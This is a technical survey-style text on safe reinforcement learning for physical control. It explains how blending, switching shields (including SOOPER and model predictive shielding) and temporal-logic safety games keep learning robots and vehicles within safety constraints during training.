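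During the racing runs, the weights were at first spread almost evenly over their range and slowly moved towards 1, but the controller still occasionally received a larger share late in training. CHEQ crashed less often than CORE and Bayesian Controller Fusion. Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) later trained it on a real polishing robot in *CHEQ-ing the Box*. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) uses a related rule that multiplies a learned critic's influence on a planner by $e^{-\kappa\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the disagreement and $\kappa$ a constant. That rule has no thresholds, so any disagreement reduces the critic's influence.

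### Why the learner must know the weight

CHEQ stores the learner's own action and gives $\lambda$ to the learner as an input. CORE and Bayesian Controller Fusion instead train on the executed mixture, as if the learner had chosen it. Cramer and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task where the learner must keep a pole balanced upright on a cart. They used a deliberately bad controller that always pushes the cart left with the same force.

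| What the learner trains on | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Weight rising from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The executed mixture | Fails | Fails |
| Its own action | Learns | Fails |
| Its own action, with λ visible | Learns | Learns |

Suppose first that the weight is fixed at 0.5 and the controller pushes with a force of −1. When the pole is upright and still, the best executed force is 0. A learner that trains on executed forces learns this and chooses 0, but the executed force is then $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0 = -0.5$, and the pole falls. More data doesn't help, because 0 really is the best executed force. A learner that trains on its own actions learns to choose 1, which cancels the controller's push and keeps the pole upright, even if the learner has no information about the controller.

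Once the weight changes, that knowledge goes out of date. To cancel the controller's push, the learner has to choose

$$a_{\text{learner}} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 1 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.8$ and 0 at $\lambda = 1$. If the learner can't observe $\lambda$, the same action in the same state has different results at different times, and the replay buffer mixes steps from all of them. As with a controller that has an internal state, the problem is no longer Markov. Adding $\lambda$ to the learner's input makes it Markov again.

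Training on the mixture causes a further problem when the learner's weight starts low. The buffer then holds mostly actions close to the controller's, but each update uses the critic's value estimates for the learner's own actions, which may be very different. The critic has to extrapolate far from its data, and the actor moves towards whichever actions the critic overestimates. In the cart-pole test, the learner diverged early and did not recover as its weight rose.

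The constant push makes the test an extreme case, but racing experiments with modified versions of the older methods gave similar evidence. Cramer and colleagues changed CORE and Bayesian Controller Fusion to train on the learner's own action with $\lambda$ visible. The new version of CORE had a higher final return and fewer crashes than the original. The new version of Bayesian Controller Fusion also had fewer crashes but only matched the original's final performance, possibly because it had to average the original's separate weights for each part of the action into one.

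Training a critic on executed actions can work, however, if the learner takes the mixing into account. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, do this for base policies learned from demonstrations, which may choose different actions in the same state. Their critic estimates the value of the sum of the base action and the correction. When they update the actor, they add the base action to each proposed correction before evaluating it with the critic. On the cart, a learner trained this way would compare executed forces and could discover that it has to push right. The cart-pole learner therefore fails because it ignores the controller when it chooses an action, and training its critic on executed actions would not cause the failure on its own.

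Dodeja and colleagues also use uncertainty, but in the opposite direction from CHEQ. They apply the learner's correction only where the *base policy* is uncertain, and gradually lower the threshold until the correction applies everywhere. This speeds up learning because the learner explores where there is most to improve. It is not a safety measure, since the learner starts experimenting where the base policy is least reliable.

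### Weighting by danger

Disagreement among critics shows that the learner lacks experience, not that it is in danger. On an unfamiliar but wide and straight road, the critics may disagree although nothing can go wrong. Near the edge of a familiar track they may agree, and the learner then has full control even though it adds random variation to its actions to explore.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, set the weight from a safety margin instead. Their method, AutoSafe, needs a function that gives the margin for each state and action and is negative when the action is unsafe. The learner's actions vary, so their margin has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The controller's action has a margin $m$. Suppose that the margin changes in a straight line as the executed action moves from one proposal to the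 other. The mixture then has a mean margin of $\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)m$ and a standard deviation of $\lambda\sigma$. To keep the probability of an unsafe action low, the mean should be at least $\beta$ standard deviations above zero:

$$\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)m \ge \beta\lambda\sigma.$$

If the learner's action alone does not meet this condition, the largest share it can have is

$$\lambda = \frac{m}{m - \mu + \beta\sigma}.$$

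For example, suppose the controller's action leaves a margin of 0.5 m, and the learner's leaves 0.1 m on average with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. For $\beta = 2$, which allows about a 2% chance of an unsafe action if the margin is normally distributed, the weight on the learner's action is $\lambda = 0.5/0.6 \approx 83\%$. Blending moves the average action towards the controller's and multiplies the variance of the learner's exploration by $\lambda^2$, so the learner explores less as danger approaches.

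Cao and colleagues also argue that the learner learns more from a smooth blend than from a sudden takeover. If the controller replaces an unsafe action entirely, every unsafe action in that state has the same result, and the learner gets little information about how to change its action. In a blend, a slightly better proposal gives a slightly better result. In their simulated benchmarks, AutoSafe trained stably and was about as safe as methods that switch abruptly.

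CHEQ needs only a controller, but AutoSafe needs more prior knowledge: a controller that gives a safe action in every state and a way to measure the margin. The straight-line assumption holds at best for small differences between the two proposed actions.

### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

Suppose an obstacle stands directly ahead. The controller steers 20 degrees to the left and the learner 20 degrees to the right, and either would avoid it. The executed angle, counting right as positive, is

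$$-20(1-\lambda) + 20\lambda = 40\lambda - 20,$$

which is zero at $\lambda = 0.5$. The car drives straight into the obstacle. If it takes at least 10 degrees to get past, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a crash. A gradual handover is then worse than an abrupt one, because the weight passes through the dangerous range on its way from the learner to the controller.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes this problem for vehicles, such as powered wheelchairs, that combine a person's commands with a computer's. It shows that a weighted average treats each party as having a single best option, with other options getting worse the further they are from it. This is false when there are two good ways around an obstacle. Bayesian Controller Fusion has the same defect, since the product of two equally wide normal distributions peaks halfway between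 them. The product is also narrower than either distribution, so it gives the bad action more confidence than the learner and the controller gave their good ones. Trautman proposes that the computer keep several options open and take the person's command into account when choosing among them. With a learner in place of the person, this would mean passing the obstacle on the side the learner has already chosen.

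The average of two safe actions is also safe if the safe actions form an unbroken range. This is often roughly true of steering on an empty track, so blending suits the racing task better than a road with obstacles. Cao and colleagues point out that the average of two valid commands is always valid, but by "valid" they mean within the limits of the motors, so the averaged command could still cause a collision.

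Blending can also go wrong over time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that conflicting commands may cancel out, or that the system may settle in a state that neither controller would settle in alone. For instance, if the learner accelerates and the controller brakes, the car may hold a speed that is too high for the next bend. It is difficult to prove that this never happens, and a designer who requires a proof may have to give the safe controller more weight than necessary.

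None of the confidence-based weights rules out these failures. Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe write that CHEQ "cannot provide theoretical safety guarantees". They observed few crashes, but only on the tasks they tested.

Guarantees for blended control exist, but they require a model. Cheng and colleagues prove one for CORE by using a controller designed to tolerate disturbances and treating the learner as one more disturbance. If the model's errors and the difference between the controller's and learner's proposed actions stay within known bounds, the system remains in a region around its target state, and the region shrinks as the controller's share grows. In their cart-pole simulations, the cart stayed within such a region throughout training, although the controller came from a model with errors of about 60% in mass and length. But the region is safe only if it contains no forbidden states.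 *Multi-CALF* (2025) combines an ordinary learned policy with one proven to be stable, and keeps a statistical form of that guarantee. Like CORE's, this guarantee concerns stability, which alone does not prevent a system from entering forbidden states.

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a blend with a proof of safety. At each moment, the method uses a model to simulate a takeover by the backup controller, much as in the test for a recoverable state. The smallest safety margin during or at the end of that simulation determines the blending weight. Near the boundary, the blend performs somewhat worse than a method that calculates the best safe action at every step, but it needs much less computation.

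## Handing control to the controller when danger is predicted

Blending keeps the controller involved at every step, even where nothing can go wrong. Under a *switching rule*, the learner acts alone until a prediction shows that the controller must take over immediately to keep the machine safe. The blending weight is then always 1 or 0, so no single step averages a left swerve and a right swerve into going straight ahead. Proofs are also simpler because they concern only what the controller can do after a handover, so the learner can be any neural network, however badly trained.

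The drawback is that the results depend on when the controller takes over. It can't prevent a violation if it takes over too late, but taking over too early keeps the learner out of states where it could have done better than the controller.

### Simulating the takeover before it is needed

*Model predictive shielding*, the method of Bastani, times the handover by rehearsing it. Each step proceeds as follows.

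1. The learner proposes an action.
2. A model of the dynamics gives the state to which this action would lead.
3. From that state, the program simulates the baseline controller for up to $N$ steps to find out whether the state is recoverable.
4. If it is, the machine executes the learner's action. Otherwise the controller acts.

The check applies to the state that the learner's proposed action would lead to. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ m to stop. The wall is 11.5 m away, each step lasts 0.1 s, and the learner proposes to hold its speed. That would leave 10.5 m, which is enough, so the learner continues. At the next step, the same proposal would leave only 9.5 m, so the controller brakes while the car still has 10.5 m. A check of the current state alone would have let the learner continue to 9.5 m, where the car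 could no longer stop in time.

The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts in the invariant set, where every state is recoverable. From a recoverable state, the learner's action is executed only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the controller acts, and its action also leads to a recoverable state because it continues a recovery known to succeed. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable states, all of which are safe.

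Checking each proposed action while the machine runs takes much less computation than verifying safety from every state beforehand, because the computation needed for that verification can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Each check takes at most $N$ simulated steps. If the computer runs out of time, it can treat the check as failed and hand control to the controller. The learner regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes, so a robot that runs too fast may slow down without stopping. Predictive safety filters, a related family, search for a safe plan at each step instead of simulating a fixed controller.

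Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 rad of upright. The learned policy had trained on 200-step runs, and at that length it was safe without the shield and moved farther than with it. In 1,000-step runs, its measured safety without the shield fell almost to zero, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. The shield can therefore protect a policy outside its training conditions. But the policy had already finished learning, and the simulator supplied the exact dynamics, which an engineer training on a real machine does not have.

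### Rehearsing with a learned model

The model Goodall learns during training is a *Gaussian process*, whose uncertainty is large where there is little data. A simulated recovery is then a series of ellipsoids, each of which should contain the true state with high probability. The learner's action passes if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the invariant set.

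Because risks add up over an episode, the limit for each step has to be very low, such as 1 in 10,000. An engineer could estimate the risk by simulating many random recoveries, but certifying a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about $\ln(100)/10^{-4} \approx 46{,}000$ simulations before every action. Goodall instead calculates the ellipsoids directly, which is possible because the backup controller is linear. A stricter risk limit only makes the ellipsoids larger. However, the method approximates every distribution by a normal one, and the proof assumes that the error is negligible.

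In ten simulated tasks, the shielded learner had no violations at the end of training. It had some early on, when the safety guarantee did not yet hold because the model's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. Staying safe could also lower the score. In a task that rewarded a cart for moving at a target speed, the shielded learner scored 31, while Constrained Policy Optimization scored 152 with a measured safety of 98%.

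On the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield achieved a perfect safety record but overrode the learner at every step. The robot collected exactly 1,000 points, the bonus for staying healthy for 1,000 steps. The linear controller could recover from too few states for the shield to let the learner act. Violation counts alone can therefore be misleading for a switching method, and should be reported with the share of steps overridden.

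### Learning the backup policy and the danger signal

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy alongside the learner instead of using a ready-made controller. The backup policy is trained solely to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. The learner's action is allowed if taking it and then following the backup policy keeps this probability below the step's share of the total risk. An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates the risk of the learner and the backup policy acting together. It may therefore reject an action because the learner would behave badly later, even though the backup policy could have prevented the harm.

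The guarantee depends on what the engineer knows. If the transition probabilities are known, it holds from the first step. If the method has to estimate them, the theorem requires a number of visits to every state-action pair on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the estimated risk, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $H = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first factor alone is 100 million, and the pairs to visit include the dangerous ones. Without any model, the guarantee holds only once the estimates have converged.

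RECREG mostly reached the required safety in grid worlds and similar small problems, falling short mainly in the larger ones. Goodall and Belardinelli measured this over the last 100 episodes of training, so the results exclude earlier violations. The method can also enforce rules that depend on past events. In the video game Seaquest, for example, one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A version with a learned neural model scored higher in Seaquest than the other safe methods and had a low violation rate.

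In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a real robot arm to plug a USB connector into a motherboard. Unsafe events included excessive force and contact with forbidden parts of the board. Their backup policy came from 200 human demonstrations of recovery from near-failures. A *safety critic*, trained like an ordinary critic but on violations instead of rewards, predicts the risk of a future violation and the uncertainty of that prediction. The backup policy takes over if either exceeds its threshold. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions.

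| What triggers a takeover | Unsafe events per session (mean) | Final success rate (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 71% |
| Risk, from an ordinary safety critic | 35 | 68% |
| Risk, from SEVI's critic | 32 | 66% |
| Risk or uncertainty, from SEVI's critic | 15 | 83% |

Most of the gain over the ordinary critic came from the uncertainty trigger, since the two rules that used risk alone performed about equally. A critic can predict a low risk because its training data included nothing similar, and the uncertainty trigger catches some of these cases but not all. SEVI's critic flagged 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57% when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs and 50 successful ones to set the thresholds, so the method needs some failures before it can prevent others. It also has no formal guarantee.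 Early in training, control passed repeatedly between the learner and the controller when the system was close to failure, because the learner kept proposing the same unacceptable actions.

### What the learner should learn from a takeover

When handovers are repeated, the designer must decide how the learner should use steps in which it did not act. Recovery RL stores the learner's proposed action together with the result of the backup policy's action, as if the takeover were part of the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli object that the learner may then keep proposing unsafe actions with high expected reward. RECREG instead gives every rejected action a value of zero, which is the lowest possible value because rewards in their setting are never negative.

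Daneshmand and colleagues study learners that, like the widely used algorithm PPO, improve a policy using only its own recent runs. If a controller produced part of a run, an ordinary update treats those actions as the learner's and changes the policy in the wrong direction. The standard correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies each step by the ratio of the learner's and the controller's probabilities for the action. This ratio is undefined if the controller always gives the same action in a given state, because such a controller has no probability density.

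Their solution is to leave the controller's steps out of the sum:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t:\, s_t \in M} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of the learner and controller together, $M$ is the set of states in which the learner acts, and $R$ is the return of the whole run, including takeovers. The controller does not change when the learner's parameters change, so its actions add no terms to the derivative, but they still affect $R$. If a takeover ends in a fall, the lower return counts against the learner's actions that led to it.

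This matters most when the controller is unreliable. On the four-legged Ant, 8.7% of the controller's takeovers ended in a fall. The complete method, which also imitates successful recoveries, reached the target reward in all ten training runs, while none of the five comparison methods reached it in any run. Importance sampling with capped ratios avoids the worst instability, but it lost 40% of the reward on the same robot. Because the formula optimises the learner and controller together, Daneshmand and colleagues keep the controller active after training.

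### SOOPER's running account of cost

SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, adds the cost already incurred in an episode to a cautious forecast of the cost still to come. The learner acts only while this total stays below the limit $d$. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

The forecast comes from a probabilistic model of the dynamics. After $n$ episodes, the model predicts a next state $\mu_n(s,a)$ with an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. In practice the model is an ensemble of neural networks, and their disagreement supplies $\sigma_n$. Many different dynamics are compatible with the data, and the safe course would be to calculate the controller's cost under the worst of them. That search is intractable, so SOOPER simulates only the predicted dynamics and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

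$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(C(s_k,a_k) + w\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

The simulation starts in state $s$ with the learner's action $a$, then follows the baseline policy. $C$ is the cost of a step, and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. If $w$ is large enough, $Q$ is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible dynamics.

At step $t$, the learner's action goes ahead if

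$$c + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $c$ is the discounted cost incurred so far. The factor $\gamma^t$ is needed because $Q$ discounts future costs from step $t$, while the budget counts from the start of the episode. Take $d = 5$, $c = 2$ and $\gamma^t = 0.9$, which is roughly step 10 at a discount factor of 0.99. If $Q = 3$, the total is $2 + 0.9 \times 3 = 4.7$ and the learner continues. If $Q = 3.5$, the total is 5.15 and the baseline policy takes over. The dividing line is $Q = 3/0.9 \approx 3.33$.

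A learner that has caused little cost so far has more of its budget left and can enter states that the baseline policy would avoid. Because of discounting, the test also becomes more lenient as the episode goes on. At step 300, $\gamma^t$ is about 0.049, so if $c$ is still 2, the learner may continue with a $Q$ of up to 61. An engineer who considers a crash equally bad at any time would therefore need a discount factor very close to 1 or short episodes.

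### How ended simulations teach the learner to do better

SOOPER trains the learner mainly in simulated runs of the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. If the cost test fails during a run, the run ends, and the learner's final reward is a cautious estimate of the return the baseline policy would have collected from that point.

Suppose a fast route earns a discounted reward of 6 before the test fails, at a point where $\gamma^t = 0.9$, and the baseline policy would earn 10 from there. The route is worth $6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 15$. The learner comes to prefer a route that avoids the handover if one earns 18, but does better to accept the handover if the best such route earns only 12. The learner therefore learns to avoid handing over exactly where it can outperform the baseline policy within the budget. The final reward is calculated under the worst plausible dynamics, so it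 somewhat understates the value of a handover.

This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which any standard algorithm can solve. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner kept triggering handovers and incurring high costs in a simulated race car and a cart-pole task, because its training included no signal that a handover had occurred. They also tested a version that kept the cost test but trained the learner directly on costs, using an existing algorithm for constrained problems. That version stayed safe but learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards.

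Good behaviour may fail the cost test at first only because the model is uncertain about it. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus to the simulated reward for visiting states and actions with a large $\sigma_n$. When the learner visits them in reality, the new data reduce the uncertainty, $Q$ falls, and more actions pass the test. In the cart-pole task, the learner explored too little without the bonus, while a very large bonus lowered reward in the short run.

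### The guarantees and what they assume

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within $d$ in every training episode. The proof resembles the one for model predictive shielding. At the start, the baseline policy can complete the episode within this limit. The learner may take each later action only if the baseline policy could still do so afterwards, so the baseline policy can always take over at the next step without exceeding the limit.

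A further theorem concerns *regret*, the reward lost over all $N$ episodes compared with the best policy that respects the budget. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2} \sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from the data. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, the bound on the average loss per episode would shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so 100 times as many episodes would cut it to a tenth. In general $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the average loss is certain to vanish only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$. That is true of very smooth dynamics but not of all dynamics.

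Both theorems assume a calibrated model, meaning that with probability $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie within the model's error bounds for *every* state and action, including those the learner has never tried. No one has proved this for an ensemble of neural networks, whose members can agree and all be wrong. Engineers can test calibration only on states and actions they have data for, but a safety test is most useful for the others. Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's estimates were reliable in their experiments.

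The theorems also require known constants that limit how abruptly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change. The race car experiments break this assumption because the cost jumps from zero to the car's kinetic energy at the edge of an obstacle.

Even when the constants are known, the resulting penalty weight can be very large. It is proportional to $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(1+\sqrt{m})/\sigma$ for $m$ state variables and noise of size $\sigma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $m = 6$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the remaining factors equal to 1, the weight is about 3,400. An uncertainty of 0.001 in a single step would then add 3.4 to the forecast, most of a budget of 5. Wendl and colleagues tried several weights in the cart-pole task. Higher weights kept the cost within budget more reliably but gave worse performance.

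The baseline policy must respect the budget under all dynamics considered plausible before training, and its future cost from every state must also be no higher than the best policy's. The safety argument above uses only the baseline's cost from the starting states. A high cost from any other state raises $Q$ and makes the handover happen earlier. The condition on every state matters for the regret result. For example, the racing controller could not handle some fast bends, so even with a perfect model, the test would keep the learner from entering them at speed, although a better driver could take them safely. The learner would stay within budget but might never find the fastest lap.

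### Tests in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: a race car, a robot that had to reach goals among obstacles, a cart that had to swing up a pole, and two walking robots. For each task, they trained a cautious baseline policy under altered dynamics, then let the learner continue under the true ones. The altered simulator for the race car, for example, left out the interaction between tyres and road. All methods started from the same baseline policy and ran with five random seeds. Only SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as the other methods wherever they were safe.

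The theory assumes that normally distributed noise is added to the next state. In further runs, Wendl and colleagues instead disturbed the actions, which range from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25 in either direction. SOOPER still stayed within the budget on all five tasks, although the baseline policies had been trained without this noise. It also reached similar final performance from three baseline policies that differed in how cautious they were. In a version of the pole task where the learner saw only three small greyscale images at a time, they found that only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training.

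The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them or leaving the arena. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy. The baseline policy came from a simulator, and training then continued on the real car, with delays in both its motors and the motion-capture system that tracked it. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within budget throughout. In a second test, the baseline policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, or about ten minutes, and SOOPER again improved on it within budget.

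These are strong results for a method that trains on a real vehicle, but they are average costs, so they do not show that the car never touched a tyre.

### SAILR, MASE and ActSafe

SAILR (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), MASE (Wachi et al., 2023) and ActSafe (As et al., 2025) are earlier methods that pursue the same goal under different assumptions.

| Method | What it needs | Safety during training | Performance |
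|---|---|---|---|
| SAILR | A safe backup policy | Proved for the learner and backup policy together | Good final policy, if takeovers die out |
| MASE | An emergency stop that works in every state | State constraints hold with high probability | Depends on the learning algorithm used with it |
| ActSafe | A calibrated model and some policies known to be safe | Expected cost within budget, with high probability | Near-best final policy |
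| SOOPER | A calibrated model and a low-cost baseline policy | Expected cost within budget, with high probability | Limited total loss over all episodes |

SAILR hands control to the backup policy when the learner's action appears less safe than the backup policy's by more than a set margin. Like SOOPER, it treats a takeover as the end of a run, but the designer must set the reward at that point by hand. Wendl and colleagues point out that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on takeovers becoming rare, and that no stated conditions ensure this.

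MASE requires an emergency stop that can, in effect, stop the system instantly in any state, which is hard to provide. A slow-moving robot arm may come close, but a car at 28 m/s in a bend does not, because braking takes time and can itself cause the accident.

ActSafe is the method closest to SOOPER, but it explores without regard to the task's reward before it looks for a good policy. Its reward guarantee covers only the final policy, so the car could drive safely but very slowly for most of its training. SOOPER explores while it learns the task, so its guarantee can cover the reward lost during training.

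Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a simple backup policy of the kind used in SAILR, on a navigation task where they halved the goal's radius to make it harder to find. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal both as its backup and as the learner's starting point. When they kept that starting point but used a hand-written braking rule as the backup, costs stayed within budget but learning was slower. Learners that started from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes with either backup.

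## Computing a shield from a safety rule and a model

Alshiekh and colleagues use a written safety rule and a coarse model instead of a baseline controller. Before training begins, their program uses the rule and the model to work out which actions are safe in each situation.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed one lets in nothing. Users draw between 0 and 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the level in an unknown way, so the learner has to discover by trial and error how to operate the valve with less energy.

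### Writing the rule in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes sequences of time steps. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the valve is open", and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→). Further operators refer to time:

- $X\,p$ means that $p$ is true at the next step.
- $G\,p$ means that $p$ is true now and at every later step.
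- $F\,p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- $p\;U\;q$ means that $q$ becomes true at some point and $p$ stays true until then.

The formula $G(r \lor X g)$ requires that at every step, either $r$ is true now or $g$ is true at the next step. If $r$ means "the level is above 4 litres" and $g$ means "the valve is open", the valve must be open one second after any moment when the level is 4 litres or less.

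The full rule for the tank, with one step per second, is

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\land\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\land\; & G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \to XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}\big) \\
\land\; & G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \to XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open}\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the second line, a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for two more steps, which makes three seconds in all. The last line sets the same rule for opening.

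"The tank never overflows" is a *safety specification*, because every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Goodall and Belardinelli call the steps up to a violation a *bad prefix*, since nothing that happens after the tank overflows can make the sequence comply. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a *liveness* property and has no bad prefix, because a drone that has not arrived yet may still do so. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shield can still help with liveness properties by keeping the learner out of states that make success impossible, such as having an empty battery halfway to the destination.

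### From the formula to an automaton

A program can translate a safety formula into a *safety automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads what happens at each step and moves to an error state as soon as the rule is broken. The tank's automaton has to remember how long the valve has kept its setting, and six states are enough for this:

1. closed for at least three seconds, and free to open
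2. open for one second
3. open for two seconds
4. open for at least three seconds, and free to close
5. closed for one second
6. closed for two seconds

The automaton tracks only whether the water level is below 1 litre, between 1 and 99, or above 99. It treats the lowest and highest ranges as violations, which leaves a one-litre margin at each end.

The model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an *abstraction*, describes how the level changes, which the automaton does not. The model has 100 states, one for each litre. Each second, the level rises by between 0 and 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by between 0 and 1 litre if it is closed. The model leaves out the heater and the energy bill because the rule doesn't depend on them.

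An abstraction must allow everything the real environment can do. It may also allow things that never happen, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary but not unsafe. The model can therefore be far simpler than the environment in which the learner trains.

### The safety game

An action may be harmless now and still make a violation unavoidable. If the tank holds 97 litres one second after the valve opened, no rule has been broken, but the valve has to stay open for two more seconds and could let in another 4 litres. The shield must therefore account for future steps, and Alshiekh and colleagues do this by solving a *safety game* between the environment and the system. The environment picks the next observation from those the model permits, and the system then chooses an action. The system wins if it never reaches the error state.

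The environment plays as an opponent, so the probabilities drop out. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that sometimes drifts north-east when it tries to fly north. In the game, the wind blows whenever that does the most damage, however rarely it blows in reality. (Shields that tolerate a stated risk keep the probabilities.)

Each state of the tank's game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model, which gives $6 \times 100 = 600$ combinations. The error state and the *paradise state* bring the total to 602. The paradise state represents every case in which the tank does something that the model excludes. The system wins from there because it only has to be safe in environments that fit the model.

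The algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the set of states that already break the rule. It adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever action the system takes, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. According to Könighofer and colleagues, this takes time proportional to the size of the game. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the system can stay safe forever.

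Near the bottom of the tank, the first pass removes from the winning region the state in which the level is between 1 and 2 litres and the valve must stay closed for one more second, because the level could fall below 1 litre. The second pass removes the state in which the level is between 2 and 3 litres and the valve must stay closed for two more seconds. If the level is between 3 and 4 litres and the valve is open and free to close, the state stays in the winning region because the valve can remain open. But closing the valve could lead to the state that the second pass removed, so the shield forbids closing it below 4 litres.

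Near the tank's upper limit, opening the valve causes three seconds of inflow, which may add $3 \times 2 = 6$ litres if nobody draws water. Since $93 + 6 = 99$, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Neither 93 nor 4 appears in the rule. An engineer could work out both limits by hand for one tank, but with several interacting rules the limits depend on one another and are easy to get wrong.

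The winning region corresponds to the recoverable states in Bastani's method. It is usually larger, because it includes every state from which some strategy can keep the system safe, not just those from which one particular controller can. However, Bastani's method assumes exact dynamics, while the shield must keep the system safe under every behavior that a coarse model allows, so the shield may still be stricter.

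### Before or after the learner's choice

If $g$ is the present state of the game, $l$ the latest observation, $\delta$ the function that gives the next game state and $W$ the winning region, a preemptive shield offers the learner the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}.$$

A post-posed shield passes on the learner's action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe action, which the designer can choose arbitrarily. When the valve is closed and the tank holds 95 litres, the preemptive shield offers the learner only "close", while the post-posed shield lets the learner propose "open" but keeps the valve closed.

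The preemptive version needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. The post-posed version works with any learning algorithm and can even protect a policy that has finished training, but if it replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, the replacement may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, and selects one from outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

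After a correction, the learner can either penalize the rejected action or credit it with the reward of the action that replaced it. In both cases, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the post-posed shield must stay in place after training.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields are *correct*, meaning that no sequence of events breaks the rule and the learner always has at least one action available. The proof is by induction, as for model predictive shielding, with the winning region in place of the recoverable states. The system can reach the error state only if the environment first does something that the model excludes.

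*Minimal interference* means that the shield forbids an action only when it has to. For any forbidden action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and that gives every event the model permits a positive probability. In that environment, the action would risk a violation no matter what the learner did afterwards. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the same shield as the most permissive one, meaning that it allows every action that at least one correct shield for the model allows.

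The shield is minimal only relative to the model, though. Suppose the users always draw at least half a litre a second. The level can then rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe. The shield still forbids it because the model doesn't include this minimum draw.

### When a learner still converges

Some learning algorithms, such as tabular Q-learning under standard conditions, are proven to converge to the best policy. This guarantee still holds with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. The learner then converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may collect less reward than the best policy overall.

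For this to hold, the learner generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. If it observes only the water level, the command "close" sometimes closes the valve and sometimes has no effect, depending on how long the valve has been open. A learner that cannot observe its blending weight has the same problem. The environment's state is enough when the rule concerns only the present moment, such as "never touch a wall", and the model's state follows from the latest observation, because the shield then needs no memory.

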